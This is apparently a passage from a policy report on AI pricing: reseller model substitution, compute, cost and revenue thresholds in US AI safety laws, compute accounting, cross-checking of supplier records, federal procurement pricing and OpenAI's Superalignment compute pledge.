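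Fingerprinting is probabilistic, so a failed test is evidence of a swapped model but not proof. The 24 tests also covered only three services, which Zhang and colleagues chose partly for their popularity, and the results provide little evidence about the other 14. The failures still cast doubt on some of the 187 papers, which may report results from a model other than the one they name.

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, ran a broader test that November. They bought access to GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both from 20 resellers, ten that charged less than the official service and ten that charged the same or more. For each model, they picked 25 questions that the real model usually answers correctly and cheaper models often miss. They asked each question five times through the resellers and five times through the official service.

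Seven of the ten cheaper resellers gave results significantly different from the official service's for at least one model, compared with two of the other ten. If price made no difference, a gap at least that large would appear about 7 per cent of the time, so the link with price is only suggestive. Wu and colleagues also did not choose the resellers at random. When they repeated the test 11 to 18 days later, six resellers failed again, but seven of the 35 combinations of reseller and model had switched between pass and fail. They did not compare the official service with itself over the same interval, so how often it would fail that test is unknown.

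Passing the test is weak evidence that a reseller is serving only Astra. Wu and colleagues checked their test by mixing real Astra answers with answers from GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI's much cheaper model. When Luna supplied a quarter of the answers, the test flagged the mixture in only 4 per cent of simulations. A reseller could send every fourth request to Luna, cut its input cost by about a quarter, and almost always pass.

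A failure doesn't prove substitution either, because some resellers add their own instructions to each request, which can change a genuine model's answers. Whatever the cause, the worst result, 41 per cent correct on Opus 5 against 100 per cent officially, would cancel out a 60 per cent discount, because the cost per correct answer would be about the same as buying direct. Ordinary work would probably show a smaller gap, because Wu and colleagues chose questions that cheap models get wrong.

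Five resellers also reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service for identical requests. On Opus 5, a request with 1,000 input and 200 output tokens costs one cent at list price and 0.4 cents at 60 per cent off. If the reseller billed the extra tokens at the cached rate, 4,200 of them would reduce the real discount to 52 per cent, and 60,000 would raise the cost to 1.6 cents, more than the list price. Wu and colleagues confirmed that one of the five charged customers for the extra tokens. They could not confirm this for the other four, which did not let them check the account balance.

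Services can differ without anyone being dishonest. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) studied open-weight models, which many companies host. In the last quarter of 2025, hosts of the same model charged similar list prices but differed in speed, the length of text they accepted and how they handled errors. Compared with using the developer's own service, choosing the host separately for each request cut the cost of one model by 37.8 per cent and raised the speed of another by about 90 per cent. Li and colleagues did not test whether the answers were equally good. They work for AI Ping, which collected the data and routes such requests, so they have an interest in showing that routing is worthwhile.

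### A record sheet and a fixed-budget test

Li and colleagues define a hosted model by its version, host, interface, text limit, price, speed, reliability and date. A record of a buyer's access needs to include most of these, along with the safeguards and permissions that matter for closed models.

| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
| Price | Effective price, tokens by type, and the date the rate ends |
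| Route | The developer, a cloud company or a reseller |
| Version | The dated snapshot, or the general name and the day of use |
| Settings | Effort, speed and maximum length of input |
| Tools | Those the buyer has switched on, not those on offer |
| Limits | Tokens per minute, monthly cap, and hours needed to reach it |
| Safeguards | Share of requests refused or rerouted, and the model that answered |
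| Permission | Restricted models and programmes, with any conditions |
| Data terms | How long the seller keeps requests |

The sheet describes access but does not give a single measure of it. An analyst can get one by giving each buyer the same tasks and the same budget and counting the results.

1. Choose tasks that resemble the buyers' real work, including some that safeguards may flag, and keep them private so that no model has trained on them.
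2. Write the rules for a correct result before any model runs.
3. Set a cash budget and a deadline. Each buyer pays its own effective price, and the deadline brings rate limits into play.
4. Let each buyer use its own models and permissions, with the same software and effort setting where possible.
5. Count every attempt, including failures, refusals and rerouted requests.
6. Report completed tasks by type, and repeat the test to see how much the result varies.

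Suppose the set has 150 ordinary programming tasks and 50 security tasks, the budget is $1,600, and an attempt costs $20 at list price. One laboratory pays list price and has permission to use Mythos 5.2. The other uses Fable 5.2 at 60 per cent off, so its attempts cost $8. Each laboratory gets one attempt per task, with the same mix of ordinary and security tasks. The success rates in this example are invented.

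| | Mythos at list price | Fable at 60% off |
|---|---:|---:|
| Attempts the budget covers | 80 | 200 |
| Programming tasks completed (60% success for both) | 36 of 60 | 90 of 150 |
| Security tasks completed (80% against 10%) | 16 of 20 | 5 of 50 |
| Total completed | 52 | 95 |

The discounted laboratory makes 2.5 times as many attempts and completes 1.8 times as many tasks overall, but it completes fewer than a third as many security tasks. With a larger budget, it could retry the 45 security tasks it failed, though many would go to the older model again. The other laboratory could complete about 40 of the 50 security tasks by spending $1,000 on them alone. A single total of completed tasks would not show this difference, and the total would depend on how many security tasks the analyst put in the set.

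With these success rates, chance would also typically move the Fable laboratory's total by about 12 tasks either way and the Mythos laboratory's by about 8, so a gap of five tasks between two buyers would be very weak evidence of a real difference.

The result also goes out of date quickly. In November 2026 Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2, which had token prices a fifth lower. The score on FrontierCode 2.0, a programming test, rose from 32.4 to 49.1 per cent. If both models use the same number of tokens per attempt, the same budget would complete about 1.9 times as many of those tasks as a month earlier, even without a negotiated discount.

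## Applying spending and revenue thresholds in AI law

Regulators cannot run a fixed-budget test on every AI developer, so most AI safety laws use a simpler number to decide which ones to supervise: the amount of computing used to develop a model, the market value of that computing, or the developer's revenue. Developers above the threshold usually have to publish a safety plan and report serious incidents, while those below it have lighter duties or none. When the threshold is in dollars, whether a developer exceeds it can depend on which discounts, fees and market prices the regulator counts.

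### From cost tests to revenue tests

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have covered an AI model if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations (single calculations, such as additions) and the computing was worth more than $100 million. The bill's text is in AGORA, a public archive of AI legislation, under the title *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024).

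The developer would have had to value the computing at "the average market prices of cloud compute at the start of training", regardless of what it had actually paid, and its estimate only had to be reasonable. Starting in 2027, a state agency could have changed the operations threshold but not the dollar threshold, as the law firm blog Inside Global Tech noted. The dollar threshold would have risen with California's consumer prices, which have little to do with GPU rental prices.

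New York's legislature passed a similar formula in the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (New York State Assembly, 2025), known as the RAISE Act. The Assembly's first draft used "average market prices" and counted all the computing used to train a model. The version that passed used "average published market prices of cloud compute in the United States" and counted only the "final training run". This wording keeps private contracts out of the average and leaves out computing used for experiments and abandoned attempts.

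The 2025 act also covered distilled models, which learn from the outputs of a larger model. If the larger model was over the threshold, the distilled model was covered at a compute cost of only $5 million. But the act's duties applied only to developers that had spent over $100 million in total on computing for covered models. Any developer that had trained a full-sized covered model had spent that much by definition, so this condition mattered only to companies whose covered models were all distilled. For example, a company that had spent $6 million on each of ten distilled models would have had no duties, because its total was only $60 million.

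California replaced the cost test with a revenue test in SB 53, which became law in September 2025. The July analysis in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) proposed a $100 million revenue threshold to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups. By September the threshold was $500 million, an increase the committee listed among several changes that addressed opponents' concerns. The number is therefore better understood as a political compromise than as an estimate of risk.

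New York then followed California. Its amended RAISE Act (New York State Senate, 2026) drops the cost test and the rule on distilled models. The governor signed it on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. In July, Illinois adopted the same thresholds and added yearly independent audits in its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly).

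In Congress, the FRONTIER Act bill would set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later substantial modifications, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would bring back the cost test instead of counting operations. It would measure cost at "the prevailing market price of cloud computing in the United States", as determined by the Secretary of Homeland Security, not the developer.

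| Law or bill | Test for the model | Test for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | Over 10²⁶ operations and over $100m | None |
| RAISE Act, as passed in 2025 | Over 10²⁶ operations and over $100m, or distilled and over $5m | Over $100m of computing in total |
| SB 53, RAISE Act as amended, Illinois's law | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over $500m of revenue for the heavier duties |
| FRONTIER Act, introduced July 2026 | Over 10²⁶ operations | Duties increase with size |
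| AI Kill Switch Act, introduced July 2026 | Over $100m | At least $500m of revenue from the technology |

The FRONTIER Act has separate tiers for "large" and "very large" developers. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, who supports the bill, says licensed independent organisations would assess the very large developers' safety frameworks. The bill was still before a House committee in September 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*.

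### One training run at three prices

Suppose a developer trains a model for 70 million GPU-hours on H100 chips. An H100's peak speed is about 989 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit number format common in training, and a well-run training job might reach 40 per cent of that:

989 trillion × 0.40 × 3,600 seconds × 70 million hours ≈ 10²⁶ operations

The exact answer is 0.3 per cent below 10²⁶, so this example assumes the run went slightly over. The run's value depends on the hourly price of renting an H100. Of the three prices below, $0.94 on a marketplace and $7.40 at the largest clouds are roughly the ends of the range, and $2.60 is about 10 per cent above SemiAnalysis's one-year contract price for March 2026.

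| Rule for the model | $0.94 an hour: $66m | $2.60 an hour: $182m | $7.40 an hour: $518m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations and cost (SB 1047, RAISE Act of 2025) | Outside | Covered | Covered |
| Cost alone (AI Kill Switch Act) | Outside | Covered | Covered |
| Operations alone (SB 53, amended RAISE Act, Illinois's law, FRONTIER Act) | Covered | Covered | Covered |

The $500 million tests apply to the revenue of the developer and its affiliates, so the $518 million training cost does not trigger them.

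The run is worth $100 million at $1.43 an hour, so it exceeds that threshold at both of the higher prices. If a law requires both 10²⁶ operations and $100 million, the choice of benchmark price affects only runs of this kind between 70 million and about 106 million hours, because shorter runs fall below the operations threshold and longer ones exceed $100 million even at $0.94 an hour. The 246 million H100-hours that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4 would be worth $231 million at that lowest price.

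The benchmark price matters much more when a law uses only a cost test, as the AI Kill Switch Act does. At $7.40 an hour, $100 million buys about 13.5 million hours, or 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations. At $0.94, it buys 1.5 × 10²⁶, about eight times as many.

Newer training methods also weaken the link between operations and cost. In an 8-bit number format, an H100 can do about twice as many operations an hour. A run at 40 per cent of that speed would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 35 million hours, worth $91 million at $2.60 an hour, so it would meet the operations threshold but not the cost threshold. The state laws refer to "integer or floating-point operations" without giving less weight to the simpler ones.

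### What a market price fixes, and what it leaves open

Valuing computing at a market price removes the effect of a private discount. If the developer has a secret rate of $1.30 an hour, its invoices for the run come to $91 million, but a regulator using the market price of $2.60 values the run at $182 million. The result is the same for a developer that owns its chips or one whose cloud partner donated every hour. Without this rule, two companies could train identical models, and only the one that paid more for computing would have to comply.

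The regulator or the developer still has to choose the benchmark price. A developer that wants to stay below the threshold might choose the marketplace price of $0.94, but that would be hard to defend as a reasonable assessment. Finishing the run in 100 days would take about 29,000 GPUs working together, which a marketplace of scattered machines is unlikely to supply. The on-demand list price of $7.40 is not much better evidence, since few buyers would rent that many chips at that price.

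Contracts of similar size and length would be a fairer comparison, but their prices are mostly private. New York's 2025 wording required published prices, which made the calculation easier for outsiders to check but excluded the best evidence of what large developers pay. SB 1047 had no such restriction, but a developer would have known little about other companies' private contracts.

The word "average" is also vague. The plain average of the three example prices is $3.65, which values the run at $255 million. An average weighted by the number of chips rented at each price could be much lower, and the bills do not specify which average to use. They also do not specify which chip to price. A developer that trains on its own custom chips, which no cloud company rents out, would have to convert its work into hours on some other chip.

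The date used for pricing also affects whether a law covers a model. SB 1047 and the 2025 RAISE Act used prices from the start of training, so a developer could tell then whether its model would be covered. The AI Kill Switch Act doesn't specify a pricing date. Suppose a model took 50 million H100-hours to train. At SemiAnalysis's one-year price for October 2025, $1.70 per hour, the computing was worth $85 million. At the March 2026 price of $2.35, it was worth $117.5 million. If the Secretary used current prices, an old model could become covered during a chip shortage and stop being covered during a glut.

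The Secretary could avoid much of this by publishing a reference price. At $2.50 per H100-hour, for example, the $100 million threshold would equal 40 million H100-hours for everyone. But a cost test with a fixed price is a computing test expressed in dollars, and the regulator would still need a conversion rate for every other chip.

### Which work to include in the total

To calculate spending from an hourly price, a regulator must know how many hours to count. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes seven principles for deciding this, though they were not written for any particular law.

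| Principle | Reason | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Include everything the project spent before the finished system | Developers can't hide work in earlier stages | Some research benefits many models |
| Exclude existing open resources | Anyone can use them, and records of their cost are poor | A developer could release its own unfinished model to reset the total |
| Exclude work done only to reduce risks to society | Safety work should not push a developer over the threshold | Some safety training also makes a model more capable |
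| Allow reasonable estimates | Exact records may not exist | Developers may choose favourable estimates |
| Require itemised reports | Auditors can check exclusions and estimates | Reports may contain sensitive information |
| Use separate triggers for cost and computing | A developer can lower one by raising the other | The regulator has to define both measures |
| Update thresholds and standards regularly | Technology changes quickly | Developers need time to plan |

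The first principle is mainly a response to distillation. A developer can spend heavily on a "teacher" model, use its answers to train a cheaper "student", and report only the cost of training the student. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-V3, which learned partly from DeepSeek's R1 model. The widely quoted $6 million budget for V3 leaves out the cost of training R1.

They suggest an exception to the second principle. If a developer builds on a model that it openly released itself in, say, the previous six months, a regulator might still include the cost of that model. Otherwise a company could publish a half-trained model, download it again and start counting its costs from zero.

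A developer that buys answers from another company's model has to estimate the computing used to produce them, because it knows only the price. Suppose it spends $20 million on answers, and the seller's chips cost $1.80 an hour each. The answers used about 1.7 million GPU-hours if serving them cost the seller 15 per cent of the price, or about 5.6 million if it cost half. A private discount would change the estimate again.

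Two earlier sets of rules differ from the seven principles. The 2024 guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, excludes open resources and allows reasonable estimates, but it lets a developer leave out the training of a teacher model. The European Commission's draft guidelines of June 2025 include the teacher model's training and the work of preparing data. The Commission issued final guidelines the following month. Casper and colleagues criticise some of the exclusions in the two documents, such as limiting the count to end-to-end training and leaving out discarded branches and repeated calculations.

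The hypothetical project below used 134 million H100-hours in all, at the same speed as the run above. One column covers only the final pretraining run, the main stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. The others cover the work named in SB 53 and the work that Casper and colleagues would include.

| Work | Hours (millions) | Last run only | SB 53's named items | Casper and colleagues |
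|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Last pretraining run | 55 | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 20 | | 20 | 20 |
| Training the teacher model | 30 | | | 30 |
| Producing data with the teacher | 10 | | | 10 |
| Abandoned run | 15 | | | 15 |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | 4 | | | |
| Total | 134 | 55 | 75 | 130 |
| Operations | | 0.8 × 10²⁶ | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 1.9 × 10²⁶ |

The developer is below the threshold in the first column and above it in the other two. SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires developers to count the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. It does not mention teacher models or abandoned runs. Adding the teacher and its data, as the Commission's draft does, would raise the SB 53 total from 75 million hours to 115 million.

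These differences hardly matter for the threshold in the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Even the smallest total here is nearly eight times that.

The broadest method can also count too much. If a developer uses one teacher to train five small students, each student's total would include the teacher's full 30 million hours, so a weak model could have a very high total. Casper and colleagues suggest regulating developers or families of models instead of individual models, but leave the details to others.

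### Arguments for computing, cost and revenue

By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update SB 53's definitions. It must consider whether developers can tell early that the law applies to them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. These are useful standards for comparing the three measures, though none concerns how dangerous a model is.

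A developer can estimate how many operations a large computing run will need before starting it, and private discounts do not affect the count. The amount of computing used also tends to increase with a model's abilities.

The main objection to a fixed compute threshold is that the relationship between operations and capability keeps changing. Better methods let developers build equally capable models with fewer operations, so the threshold will miss some of them, while cheaper chips will push more ordinary models over it. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* cites projections of about 30 models above 10²⁶ operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, up from a handful in mid-2026. Regular updates would help, but under SB 53 the department can only recommend them to the legislature, which has to make the change.

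A cost test can capture spending that a computing test misses. Casper and colleagues point out that data written by people is expensive but uses no computing, while data written by machines is cheap but uses a lot. A developer could therefore stay under a computing threshold by paying for more human work. A cost test prevents this only if it includes that work, but SB 1047, the 2025 RAISE Act and the AI Kill Switch Act count only the cost of computing.

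A cost threshold also allows more computing as prices fall. At $2.60 an hour, $100 million buys 5.5 × 10²⁵ operations on H100 chips. If new chips halved the price of an operation, the same sum would buy 1.1 × 10²⁶. People who want to regulate only the biggest spenders may welcome this, because smaller companies drop out of the law without new legislation. But it is a defect for anyone worried about a particular ability, such as helping someone to make a biological weapon, because a model with that ability is no safer when it becomes cheaper to train.

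Casper and colleagues would make either measure sufficient. SB 1047 required both, so a developer could avoid coverage by staying below one of them. An unrelated Illinois bill, SB 3444, uses the same two thresholds but requires only one, so the 70-million-hour run would qualify even at $0.94 an hour. The drawback of closing the loophole is that the benchmark matters for many more runs, as it does in the AI Kill Switch Act.

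SB 3444 also shows that developers may sometimes want to be above a threshold. The bill would protect developers of qualifying models from liability for some severe harms if they met certain conditions, such as publishing a safety plan. A company seeking that protection would have a reason to use the highest price it could defend.

Revenue is the easiest of the three to establish. Large companies already prepare accounts, auditors often check them, and a developer knows last year's figure before it starts training. Revenue is also a rough guide to whether a company can afford to comply, which is why the committee added the test.

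Revenue is a poor guide to risk. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors could train a frontier model and sell nothing. Under the state laws, it would have to publish a basic transparency report when it released the model and report serious incidents, but it would not need a full safety framework. The California legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and that new laws may then be necessary.

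Supporters of the revenue test can reply that it decides only how heavy the duties are, because the operations test still brings the start-up within the law. That is true of the state laws, but under the AI Kill Switch Act a company without $500 million of revenue from the technology has no duties unless the Secretary changes the definition.

### What goes into gross revenue

SB 53, the amended RAISE Act and Illinois's law all use "annual gross revenues", and none of them defines the phrase. For the largest developers, this is unimportant. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.29 billion, so it earned $500 million about every six days. For a developer near the threshold, ordinary accounting choices can decide the result:

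| Situation | Higher figure | Lower figure |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cloud companies resell the model and keep $50m | $540m paid by customers | $490m after fees |
| Customers get an average of 30% off | $700m at list price | $490m paid |
| Customers use $50m of free credits | $520m at list price | $470m paid |
| Customers prepay $60m for next year | $540m invoiced | $480m earned this year |
| The developer gives a customer $30m of its shares | $520m invoiced | $490m after the shares |

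When a developer sells model access through a reseller, its revenue depends on whether it reports those sales gross or net. Under ASC 606, a company that controls a service before the customer receives it records the customer's whole payment, while a company that only arranges the sale for someone else records its own fee or share. Anthropic records the whole payment. Another developer might let a cloud company run its model and sell it under the cloud company's own terms. If customers paid $900 million and the developer received $450 million, its revenue would be $450 million, and a revenue threshold would greatly understate how much people used its model.

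A regulator could reasonably argue that "gross revenues" should include the cloud reseller's share, whatever the accounts show. The developer could reply that it can't report money it never received, and that it may not know what the reseller charged.

In the other four rows, the accounting standard generally gives the lower figure. A seller records revenue after discounts, adds nothing for credits it gives away, and deducts most of the payments it makes to customers in shares. It records a prepayment as revenue when it delivers the service. But retailers use the similar phrase "gross sales" for a total before discounts and returns, and some tax rules use the cash a company receives. Without a definition, lawyers could argue for any of these measures. New York's new AI office can make rules to implement the act, so it could settle the question there. In California, the department can suggest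 a definition, but the legislature would have to adopt it.

Credits can also be part of a sale. Suppose a customer pays $100 million in December and receives $120 million of credits to use over the following year. The developer records almost none of the payment as revenue in the year of the sale. It eventually records the full $100 million, including the part paid for any credits that expire unused. Revenue in a given year can therefore differ from both the money received and the computing supplied.

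Bundles matter less under the state laws, because the $500 million threshold includes all revenue of the developer and its affiliates. A supermarket chain that trained a frontier model would count its grocery sales. The AI Kill Switch Act includes only revenue "from such technology", so the price of a bundle has to be divided between model use and everything else. The $100 million cloud bundle in an earlier example included between $10 million and $30 million of model use, or $25 million if the discount was shared proportionally. A company that sold 20 such bundles would have between $200 million and $600 million of revenue from model use, and the proportional figure would be exactly $500 million, just enough to qualify. On a broad reading, all $2 billion would count, because the company sells the technology as part of one product.

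The AI Kill Switch Act could also miss companies that profit from a model without selling it. If an advertising company uses a frontier model to choose which advertisements people see, it is unclear how much of its advertising revenue comes from the model.

Under the state laws, whether a developer exceeds the revenue threshold can depend on who its affiliates are. The laws define an affiliate as a person that controls the developer, that the developer controls, or that shares a controlling owner with it. A laboratory with $80 million of revenue is almost certainly above the threshold if a cloud company with $100 billion of revenue owns 51 per cent of it. If the cloud company owns 30 per cent, whether it is an affiliate depends on its other powers, such as a right to appoint directors or veto budgets. Large suppliers often invest in AI developers, so affiliation could matter more than any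 discount.

Sales between affiliates can inflate the total as well. If a laboratory has $300 million of revenue, including $60 million from a sister company that has $220 million of revenue from outside customers, their separate revenues add up to $520 million. Consolidated accounts would remove the internal sale and show $460 million. The laws count the companies' revenues "collectively" but do not mention internal sales.

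A developer near the threshold may want to report less revenue to a regulator, but it usually wants to show more to investors. This makes it less tempted to choose accounting methods that lower the figure, especially if it hopes to sell shares. A private company with no such plans has less reason to avoid those methods.

The test uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so it is slow to cover fast-growing companies. A developer that earns $300 million in 2026 and $3 billion in 2027 becomes a large frontier developer only in January 2028. Under Illinois's law, it then has 90 days to hire its first independent auditor.

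## Reporting prices, quantities and access so that others can check them

A regulator that applies a threshold for revenue or computing usually depends on the developer's own figures. These figures are easier to check when each sum of money is listed with the quantity it bought, because a reader can then divide the sum by the quantity to get a price. A wrong entry often results in a price that nobody charges or a quantity that the chips could not have supplied.

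### A form that pairs money with quantities

For each purchase, a useful report gives the payment, the physical quantity, the price basis, the discount, anything exchanged other than cash, and the conditions of access. Bills in the FOCUS format can supply most of the sums and quantities, but they leave out company shares and access permissions.

In the invented example below, a developer reserves 1,000 H100s for a year to serve customers, on the terms of the 1,000-GPU commitment described earlier. It also rents 400 B200s for six months to train a model, and its staff use another company's model at GPT-5.6 Sol's rates. The draft contains two mistakes.

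| | H100 reservation | B200 reservation | Model use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | $26.28m | $6.13m | $0.50m |
| Chips and term | 1,000 for 12 months | 400 for 6 months | None |
| Quantity | 8.76m GPU-hours, 90% used | 4.38m GPU-hours, all used | 100bn fresh input, 500bn cached input and 20bn output tokens |
| Training operations | None | 0.6 × 10²⁵ | None |
| Price basis | Committed rate, $1.80 an hour | Contracted price, $3.50 an hour | Contracted price |
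| Discount from list | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Non-cash items | None | Shares received, worth $0.88m at signing | $0.30m of credits |
| Access conditions | Fixed term, paid in advance | Exit on 60 days' notice | No restricted models; an older model answers security requests |

In the H100 column, $26.28 million divided by 8.76 million hours is $3.00 an hour, which is the list price. The developer says it paid $1.80 an hour, so it entered the list-equivalent value instead of its actual payment of $15.77 million.

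The B200 column lists 4.38 million GPU-hours, but 400 chips can supply at most 1.75 million in six months (4,380 hours). The developer had counted each B200-hour as 2.5 H100-hours without saying so. A regulator that multiplied 4.38 million hours by the speed of a B200 would get 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations and conclude that the model had passed the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵. The true figure is 0.6 × 10²⁵. The unstated conversion also makes the chips appear to cost $1.40 an hour, when they cost $3.50, or $3.00 after deducting the shares.

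The model column is consistent. The tokens cost $1.0 million at list price and $0.8 million after the discount, and the credits cover $0.3 million of that.

### Comparing records between buyers and sellers

The form can't reveal a purchase that the developer leaves out, so a regulator also needs records from the other side of the deal.

| Holder | Records | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Contracts, payments, training logs, shares and credits | The seller's costs |
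| Cloud provider | Invoices, chips allocated, hours run | What the customer's code did |
| Model provider | Tokens by type, model version, requests refused | Final customers who buy through a reseller |
| Reseller | What customers paid and what it paid the model provider | Reasoning and processing inside the model |

GPU-hours are the easiest figure to compare, because the cloud provider meters them for billing. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that providers could probably also tell whether a large job is training a model or serving one, using data they mostly already have. They could not tell which data the developer trained on, or whether it ran a particular safety test, without seeing its code.

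The developer's and provider's records of payments should match too, after allowing for timing. The developer's $15.77 million prepayment leaves its bank account in January, but the provider records it as revenue over the year. Adding up sellers' revenue can count the same chips twice. If a small cloud company rents GPUs to a hyperscaler for $100 million and the hyperscaler rents them to a laboratory for $130 million, the two sellers together report $230 million in revenue for one set of GPU-hours.

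Token counts are harder to check because only the model provider sees the whole process that produces an answer. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, warn that the provider could misreport them, and suggest comparing its counts with the logs of the cloud company that runs the model. Even a rough comparison would catch large errors. DeepSeek's machines each produced about 53 million output tokens an hour in early 2025, so a claim of a billion an hour from one similar machine would need explaining.

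Two matching records are weaker evidence when the parties share an interest, as when a cloud company owns part of the developer. A developer that runs its own chips has no outside supplier's records. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to internal suppliers, so that a company could not avoid them by calling its computing internal. Outsiders can compare the resulting figures with estimates such as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), which covers the computing that five large developers use, including rented chips.

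These checks work best against mistakes and casual misreporting. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or controlling the use of models and found that the basic technology for 15 was already in commercial use. But that finding assumed the operator would cooperate, and Ansari judged none of the 20 adequate against a state determined to evade them.

### Identifying large customers

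Banks must verify their customers' identities, and several proposals would extend this duty to cloud companies. US Executive Order 14110, issued in 2023, called for providers to identify foreign customers and report those training highly capable models. Ansari lists the order's reporting threshold as revoked. Heim and colleagues had proposed also covering domestic customers whose computing reached frontier levels.

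Such a rule covers different customers depending on whether its threshold is set in dollars or in operations. For example, a provider might have to identify any customer that spends $10 million in a year, or instead any customer that uses 5 × 10²⁴ operations, which is about 3.5 million H100-hours at the speed assumed earlier.

| Customer | H100-hours | Spending | Over $10m? | Over 5 × 10²⁴ operations? |
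|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| Start-up paying $7.40 on demand | 1.5m | $11.1m | Yes | No |
| Laboratory paying $1.80 on a long contract | 5m | $9.0m | No | Yes |
| Laboratory using donated credits | 4m | $0 | No | Yes |
| Bank running databases | 0 | $12.0m | Yes | No |

The dollar trigger covers the two customers that use the least AI computing and misses the two that use the most. Lowering it to $9 million would add the laboratory on the long contract, but no trigger based on payments would cover the one using credits.

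A customer could avoid either trigger by splitting its work between providers, unless they all reported to an agency that added up their totals. For example, five million hours split equally between two providers would put 2.5 million on each, which is below the limit.

Sales of model access are harder to monitor than sales of computing for training. Ansari points out that training customers tend to be large and easy to identify, while model providers receive huge numbers of small requests, often from other software. Monitoring individual requests also intrudes more on users' privacy than recording the size of a training run.

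### What federal agencies pay

The US government already has two methods of checking prices that it could apply to AI. Both are part of the Multiple Award Schedule, a large set of pre-negotiated contracts run by the General Services Administration (GSA).

The price reductions clause tied the government's price to another customer's. According to USFCR's *How GSA Schedule Pricing Changed*, a guide from a contracting consultancy, GSA used a vendor's disclosures to choose a benchmark customer or type of customer. If the vendor later improved that customer's terms relative to the government's, it had to act. Suppose the benchmark customer paid $80 and the government paid $75. If the vendor cut the benchmark price to $60, keeping the same ratio would lower the government's price to $56.25.

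Transactional data reporting instead requires vendors to submit the price and quantity of each item they sell through the programme, which lets officials compare vendors (Digital Commerce 360, 2026). GSA began it as a pilot and excused participating vendors from the Price Reductions Clause (GSA, 2016). In June 2025 GSA extended the reporting to more products and to cloud services, according to the accounting firm Baker Tilly. *What the Removal of the Price Reductions Clause Means* (Tutino, 2026) reports that it became mandatory for all schedule contractors in April 2026. The law firm alert *Goodbye PRC, Hello TDR* (McRitchie, Roth and colleagues, 2026) says this change eliminated the clause. Contractors and GSA had found the clause hard to administer, but GSA's inspector general had not, according to the law firm Venable's *GSA Schedule Contractors Take Note* (2025).

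The clause compared the government's price with a private customer's, while the new transaction data compare agencies' prices with one another. If every agency pays 30 per cent more than a private company does, the transaction data alone will not show it. The clause could also miss discounts, because a vendor could reward its benchmark customer with shares or credits and leave the invoice price unchanged.

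AI purchases also fit badly into a record of unit prices. Claude units on AWS's marketplace always cost one cent, so an official would see the same price for an agency that had negotiated a discount as for one that had not. An agreement at $1 per agency would appear as one unit for one dollar, whether ten or ten thousand employees used it. GSA could fix both problems by collecting the model's name, the number of tokens of each type, the number of active users and the usage limits.

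Even good data help only if officials use them. FedScoop reported GSA's claim that its 2025 expansion of transactional data reporting had produced $20.2 million in annual cost avoidance. In *FAS is Expanding the Transactional Data Reporting Rule*, GSA's inspector general called the pilot a failure, citing persistent problems with data quality and a lack of use in pricing decisions. The inspector general also found that the data did not support OneGov, the programme behind the symbolic AI prices. PRIA's *GSA Seeks Ongoing Pricing Disclosures from Suppliers* reported that GSA expected suppliers to spend $84.6 million and 935,622 hours on pricing disclosures and sales reports in one year. That estimate covers the whole supply programme, so subtracting it from the $20.2 million would not give the net benefit of the expansion.

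### Pledges to devote computing to safety

Pledges also need to be reported in both money and quantities. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. In the opening of *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date". Further down, it spread that compute "over the next four years" and promised it to the problem, to which it expected many teams to contribute.

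Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported from about six anonymous sources that the team never received anything close to that share and that managers repeatedly refused its requests for more chips. One source said that nobody had given the team a clear way to calculate the 20 per cent. It could have meant 20 per cent every year, 5 per cent a year, or very little until the fourth year. Suppose the computing secured by July 2023 supplied 100 million GPU-hours a year:

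| Reading of the pledge | First year | Four-year total |
|---|---:|---:|
| 20% every year | 20m hours | 80m hours |
| 5% every year | 5m hours | 20m hours |
| 1%, 2%, 2%, then 15% | 1m hours | 20m hours |

A team that received 2 million hours in the first year would have a tenth of what it was due under the first reading, but would be ahead of schedule under the last. Tech Brew, summarising a New Yorker investigation, put the team's actual share at around 1 to 2 per cent, on the oldest hardware.

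OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, which ruled out a large final instalment. Although the sources were anonymous, the reporting is strong evidence that the team did not get 20 per cent, however the commitment is read. It is weaker evidence about the company as a whole, because the commitment's wording allows OpenAI to count other teams' work until July 2027.

The pledge was also for 20 per cent of OpenAI's computing as of 2023. If that computing has since grown tenfold, OpenAI could meet the pledge in full by giving safety research only 2 per cent of its present total.

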